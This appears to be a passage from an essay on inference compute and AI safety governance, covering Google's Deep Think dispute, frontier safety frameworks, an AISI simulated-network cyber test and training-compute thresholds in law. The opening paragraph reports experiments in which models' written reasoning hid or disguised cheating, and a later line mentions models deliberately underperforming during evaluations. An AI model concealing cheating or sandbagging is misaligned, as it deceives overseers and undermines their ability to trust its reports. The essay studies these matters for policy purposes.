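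A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 essay, argued that longer reasoning in plain language would help people supervise models. Its author later withdrew part of the argument after concluding that more reinforcement learning on this reasoning would be bad for safety. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning hid or disguised cheating in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma models, though nobody had trained the models to conceal it.

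The same essay argued that high running costs make a stolen model harder to misuse, and make it less likely that anyone could run huge numbers of copies soon after training a model. These costs exclude people with little money, but they no longer prevent a large company from running a very large group of agents, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands for the July test alone. Some risky work is already cheap, as AISI's cybersecurity runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each.

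Any delay is probably also temporary, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling. In a reply to the essay, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that a developer could end the delay sooner by using expensive runs to produce training data for a model that gets similar results cheaply. High prices also limit safety testers, who may not be able to afford the runs that would reveal a problem before a wealthy attacker finds it.

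## Release decisions, safety frameworks and laws

Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests whether it could help people cause serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer then decides who gets access and which safeguards to add. But the developer or its customers can later make the same model more capable by giving it more inference compute or a better scaffold. In February 2026, a dispute over a Google product raised the question of whether such a change requires new safety tests.

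### The dispute over Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The first Gemini 3 version scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Google published no safety results with its February 2026 update, which scored 84.6%. Google DeepMind published a separate report on the previous generation of Deep Think, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

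Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, wrote that it would be "nuts" to skip the report after such a jump in capability. Calvin also objected to the incentives, since companies that disclose risks attract criticism while those that disclose nothing may escape it. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected an initial statement and then said that its safety framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had done extra testing and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but found it unacceptable that Google delayed the results and claimed it had no obligation to test.

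AI companies had drawn similar complaints before. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released that model without the usual safety document, and that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, weeks late.

Brown, who works for Google's competitor OpenAI, thought the critics had overlooked an earlier mistake, which was testing the model underlying Deep Think with too little compute. At the time, Deep Think seemed to be Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that used more compute. If so, anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for even more compute could already make a far more capable system. Deep Think would then make good scaffolds easier for casual users to get, but otherwise change little about safety. Brown added that most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute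 was so effective.

Brown recommends that evaluators plot performance against compute, that benchmarks take compute into account, and that safety frameworks cover realistic uses of large budgets. For example, a tester could ask what score to expect from $1,000 of inference with a very good scaffold. The 2026 conference talk repeats all three recommendations.

Mowshowitz replied that Google would have needed more tests either way. If outsiders could easily match the scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in a similar scaffold before releasing the model, and other companies should do the same with theirs. If they couldn't, the new scaffold needed its own tests. Much of the difficulty of using more compute is also in working out how to use it well. A ready-made product removes that difficulty, so somebody with $1,000 but no expertise gains a real ability.

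The updated Deep Think later turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without Deep Think, this model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Deep Think added only 7.5 points, so most of the jump probably came from the model. Outsiders could not have reproduced the jump by building a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro. Brown's argument therefore doesn't excuse this release, although it still applies when a company changes only the scaffold.

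Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports tests of the model, mainly in Deep Think mode. Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability levels. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of inference. The results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable, even with a lot of inference compute.

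A mode can therefore raise puzzle scores without making a model better at cyberattacks. But the card gives no budgets, scores or numbers of runs for this comparison, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly Google tested the mode. The finding also covers only one way of using compute, which is reasoning about several ideas at once. AISI's cybersecurity agents improved steadily when they could work for longer.

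### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of the companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and compare test results with them. Whether a new scaffold leads to new tests depends on the policy's terms for retesting.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) two months after the Deep Think dispute. Under this policy, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it checks after each post-training run whether performance has risen materially, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Versions from the same foundational training run count as one model (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises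 security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

A larger budget or a new scaffold involves no post-training run, so neither automatically leads to this check. Google also monitors its models after release and can use what it learns to update its risk assessments, but the framework doesn't require it to retest a model when somebody builds a much better scaffold.

Google's framework covers scaffolds in the first round of tests. Google will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. The framework doesn't specify a budget, a scaffold or how much effort testers should make.

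Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to allow for later improvements. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 70% on some test, the alert threshold is 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. A model that scores just under 50% would then need about 100 times as much compute to reach the critical level. But users can exceed the budgets of many evaluations by more than a factor of 100. The 20-point margin also has to allow for better scaffolds and further training before the next assessment.

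One of Google's thresholds applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at roughly the same total cost. A system that did the work at ten times the human team's cost would not meet this threshold, but it could if compute became ten times cheaper, even with no change to the model or scaffold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has stricter wording and calls for testing with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. It also covers agent systems that substantially extend what AI can do, even if the underlying model is not new. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same period required a new assessment after a large increase in capability or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A time-based rule can catch gradual progress in scaffolds that no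 single release would reveal.

Anthropic has since adopted version 3.0 of its policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the company reverse some of the changes. The index credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests. It also finds that the leading companies' updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

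Company reports have described inference compute in very different ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared them in July 2025. For cybersecurity challenges, one company reported the success rate within 12 attempts. For AI research tasks it often reported only a single-attempt rate, and for multiple-choice questions about biological risks it scored the majority vote of 32 answers. Other companies reported no tests or did not mention repeated attempts. A reader could not compare one company's biology score with another's, or with the same company's cybersecurity score.

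Some newer reports devote more space to the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate elicitation sections for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It also covers independent tests and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to what Brown recommends. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that the Code requires signatories to account for inference compute. The Code's safety chapter lists inference compute, scaffolds and tools among the things testers should adjust to bring out a model's abilities. The chapter also gives an increase in inference compute as an example of a change that can require an updated risk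 report. Even without such a change, developers of the most capable models have to update their reports at least every six months.

The Code therefore covers changes after release more directly than Google's framework does. But it sets no minimum compute budget, so a developer must still decide how much compute is enough and how large an increase matters.

### A break-in for $168

A recent cybersecurity test shows why it matters how much a capability costs to use, as well as whether a model has it. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

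GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. Even at that rate, each success would cost only about $230 on average, including the cost of failed runs, if every run cost $168.

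At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, $168 pays for 84 minutes of work. Nearly any criminal group and many individuals could afford that. This would not change much if only one run in ten succeeded, because a success would then cost about $1,700. If only one in 10,000 did, a success would cost about $1.7 million, which would exclude most individuals and small groups.

Even a price that high would give only temporary protection, since running costs keep falling. Attackers' budgets also vary. A criminal looking for many easy victims may care about the cost of each attempt, while a government after one important target could pay for thousands of attempts.

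Cost-adjusted results, such as Google's for Deep Think, are hard to interpret on their own. They help predict which method an attacker would choose, since few people would pay more for the same result. But if one method costs $168 and another $1,680, both are cheap compared with the damage from a serious break-in, and the tenfold difference hardly affects the risk.

A real attack could cost much more than the $168 in AISI's test, because the attacker would also have to get around the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, gain a first foothold in the network and avoid detection. AISI had disabled the safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But many real networks have weaker protection than Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber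 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their defenses now.

When price is no longer much of an obstacle, a developer has to rely more on safeguards and restricted access. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Restricting access also gives a company time for longer tests before a wide release.

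### Laws based on training compute

Company policies mostly focus on what a model can do. Laws also need a simple way to determine which models and developers they cover, and several use the number of operations performed in training. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are subject to additional requirements. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a revenue threshold, to determine which developers must meet its transparency rules.

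Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before testing the model, and only a few companies can afford very large training runs. It works as long as models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Inference compute weakens that relationship, because a model below a training-compute threshold may match one above it by using more compute on each task.

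Ord described the problem in a February 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The essay gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, where each order is a tenfold increase:

effective orders = training orders + 0.7 × inference orders

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute. By this rule, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷, and run with the usual inference compute. It would be below both legal thresholds despite performing like a model above both.

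Running a popular chatbot with 10,000 times the usual compute for every question would cost too much. But someone who wants to cause harm may need help with only a few tasks, and could spend heavily on those. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make a stolen or openly published model less attractive for large-scale use, but to increase the number of models capable enough for a few dangerous tasks.

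### How much training compute can inference replace?

More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The post was written in a fellowship program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but it gives the fellow's own view, not MIRI's. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight above 10²², so MIRI has a stake in whether inference compute could make such limits ineffective.

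Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens used, then averaged the top ten scores in each group to form a curve for each level of training compute. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

The ratio of these token counts is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. An increase of 1.4 orders would be 25-fold and would bring the smaller models to about 2.8 million tokens. The post doesn't explain the difference. Its groups of models each cover half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the gap in training compute is also only roughly tenfold.

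Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a token from a larger model takes more operations. Developers who increase training compute tenfold often divide the increase between more parameters and more training text. If the larger model had about three times as many parameters, each of its tokens would take about three times as many operations, and the smaller model would need only about five times as much inference compute (0.7 orders of magnitude) to match it. Measured in operations, the inference compute needed to substitute for more training could therefore be lower than either 1.16 or 1.4 suggests.

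The post's exchange rate between training and inference compute is practically the same as Ord's, although the post presents its findings as weakening Ord's warning. If one order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1.4 orders of inference, then one order of inference is worth 1/1.4, or 0.71, orders of training. The corrected figure of 1.16 raises this to 0.86, which makes Ord's concern slightly stronger.

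The better argument against Ord's example is that extra inference compute eventually stops helping. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores leveled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. A small model may therefore stop improving long before it can use 10,000 times as much compute. Ord acknowledges such plateaus but expects better methods to move them to higher token counts. The data partly support this, since the number of tokens at which models reached their highest scores generally grew over time.

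The exchange rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, extra tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller one's. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. A single rate for all tasks would therefore be misleading, even for two closely related models.

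The estimate has other weaknesses. Developers of most closed models don't publish their training compute, so those figures are rough. Each group mixes older and newer models, and a recent small model may do well partly because training methods have improved. The token counts seem to cover all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. If so, the models used only about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, far fewer than current agents use on long tasks.

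Most importantly, the analysis doesn't include repeated sampling or measure how much a better scaffold or a team of agents adds. The leveling off applies to single runs on mostly short questions, and separate attempts can still help after one run has stopped improving. The exchange rate is therefore some evidence about longer reasoning, but not about inference compute as a whole.

### Keeping or lowering the thresholds

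Ord's position has become more moderate. In a February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference scaling could break the whole approach of regulating AI by training compute. In an October report for GovAI, a research center on AI policy, Ord recommended adjusting the training-compute thresholds instead of abandoning them. Models trained with the most compute also benefit from extra inference compute, so they are still likely to be the most capable. Ruiloba Portilla also recommends adjusting the thresholds as inference scaling improves.

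The simplest adjustment is to lower the threshold. The table shows how far the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to cover a model that reaches the same ability with extra inference compute, using both versions of the exchange rate.

| Extra inference compute | Threshold at 1.4 orders | Threshold at 1.16 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
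| 100 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 times | 1.4 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

The choice between 1.4 and 1.16 matters much less than the inference budget lawmakers plan for. To allow for 10,000 times as much inference compute, they would have to divide the threshold by about 700 at the first rate or 2,800 at the second. Either would bring it close to the 10²² operations at which MIRI would begin oversight. The last row probably lowers the threshold too far, because few small models could use that much compute. A threshold that low would also cover many models that pose little danger, including some from universities and small companies.

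Ord suggests a narrower version with two thresholds. A law could cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, and models above about 10²⁴ only if their developers had trained them to use large amounts of inference compute well. This would leave out many harmless models, but regulators would have to decide what counts as such training. Almost every leading model now learns to reason at length, so the second condition might exclude few of them. The law would also miss a model that becomes dangerous only in somebody else's scaffold.

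Lawmakers could instead count inference compute toward the threshold, but whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how people use the model. Ord describes current thresholds as a way of regulating dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them. The same model could be below the new threshold in one company's product and above it in another's. Its developer might not know when the model exceeds the threshold, especially if anyone can download it.

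A threshold based on measured capabilities avoids this problem, because regulators would assess what a model can do with a large inference budget, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Ord notes that the EU could do this under the existing AI Act, because Article 51 lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. SB 53 doesn't allow a capability-based threshold. Such a threshold could cover a small model that performs unexpectedly well, but only if someone tests the model.

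### Testing at several budgets

Brown proposes doing that testing at realistic large budgets and publishing the whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues showed that one set of long runs gives a score for every smaller budget, so a full curve takes little more compute than testing at the largest budget alone. Teams of agents are an exception, because a run with 100 agents doesn't show what 10 would have achieved.

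Testing with large budgets is still expensive. At $1,000 per run, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $500,000. Large developers could afford that, but most universities and independent testers could not. These smaller groups could use fewer tasks, or save the largest budget for tasks where smaller budgets leave the result in doubt.

Zero Energy had the opposite problem, a shortage of sufficiently difficult tests. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, but experts had spent five months building the network, and both models solved it on their first attempt. A larger inference budget would have revealed nothing more about these two models, since they succeeded every time.

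Month-long tests also delay a release, and competitors may release their own models in the meantime. As a compromise, a developer could release the model to a limited group after shorter tests, continue the longer ones, and widen access if the results allow it. Google's framework similarly lets the company skip a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

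No test before release can include scaffolds that don't exist yet. Developers can leave a safety margin for them, as Google does with its alert thresholds, but forecasts of better scaffolds are too uncertain to determine how large it should be. Retesting on a fixed schedule depends less on such forecasts. If a developer retested its released models every six months with the best scaffolds then available, it could discover a new danger within about six months of its emergence. It could then restrict access to a model on its own servers, but not take back one that people had already downloaded.

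### Who should test the finished system?

A developer can't know every tool, permission and budget that customers will give its model, but the company that builds the scaffold knows these details and can change them. It seems reasonable, then, to give that company some duties, such as limiting what agents can do, keeping records and testing major changes. The developer would still be responsible for testing the model at large budgets in good general-purpose scaffolds. When one company makes both the model and the scaffold, as Google did with Deep Think, it should test the whole product.

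Current EU rules only partly follow this division. Companies that use AI in fields such as hiring or medical devices have their own duties, but the extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A scaffold uses no training compute, so a company could use one to make a model far more capable without taking on the provider's duties.

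Duties for scaffold builders have drawbacks too. A small software company is unlikely to have experts who can test for biological risks. If every minor change to a prompt required a new evaluation, companies might stop making useful improvements, including ones that make their agents safer. The rules would need to define which changes require re-evaluation, for instance a tenfold larger budget, access to new kinds of tools or a move from one agent to many.

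Criminals would ignore such duties. The developer can still watch for misuse if criminals use the model through its service, because a sudden purchase of thousands of agent-hours is visible in its records. But it may never notice someone who runs a downloaded model on rented computers. Ord points out that inference is also harder for governments to monitor than the largest training runs, because it can run in many smaller data centers.

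Rules that take effect at release also do not cover how developers use their own models before then. Ord notes that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. OpenAI used an unreleased model to run the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Google's framework covers high-risk internal use related to AI research and loss of control, but it requires deployment safeguards against misuse by outsiders only when a model is released externally.
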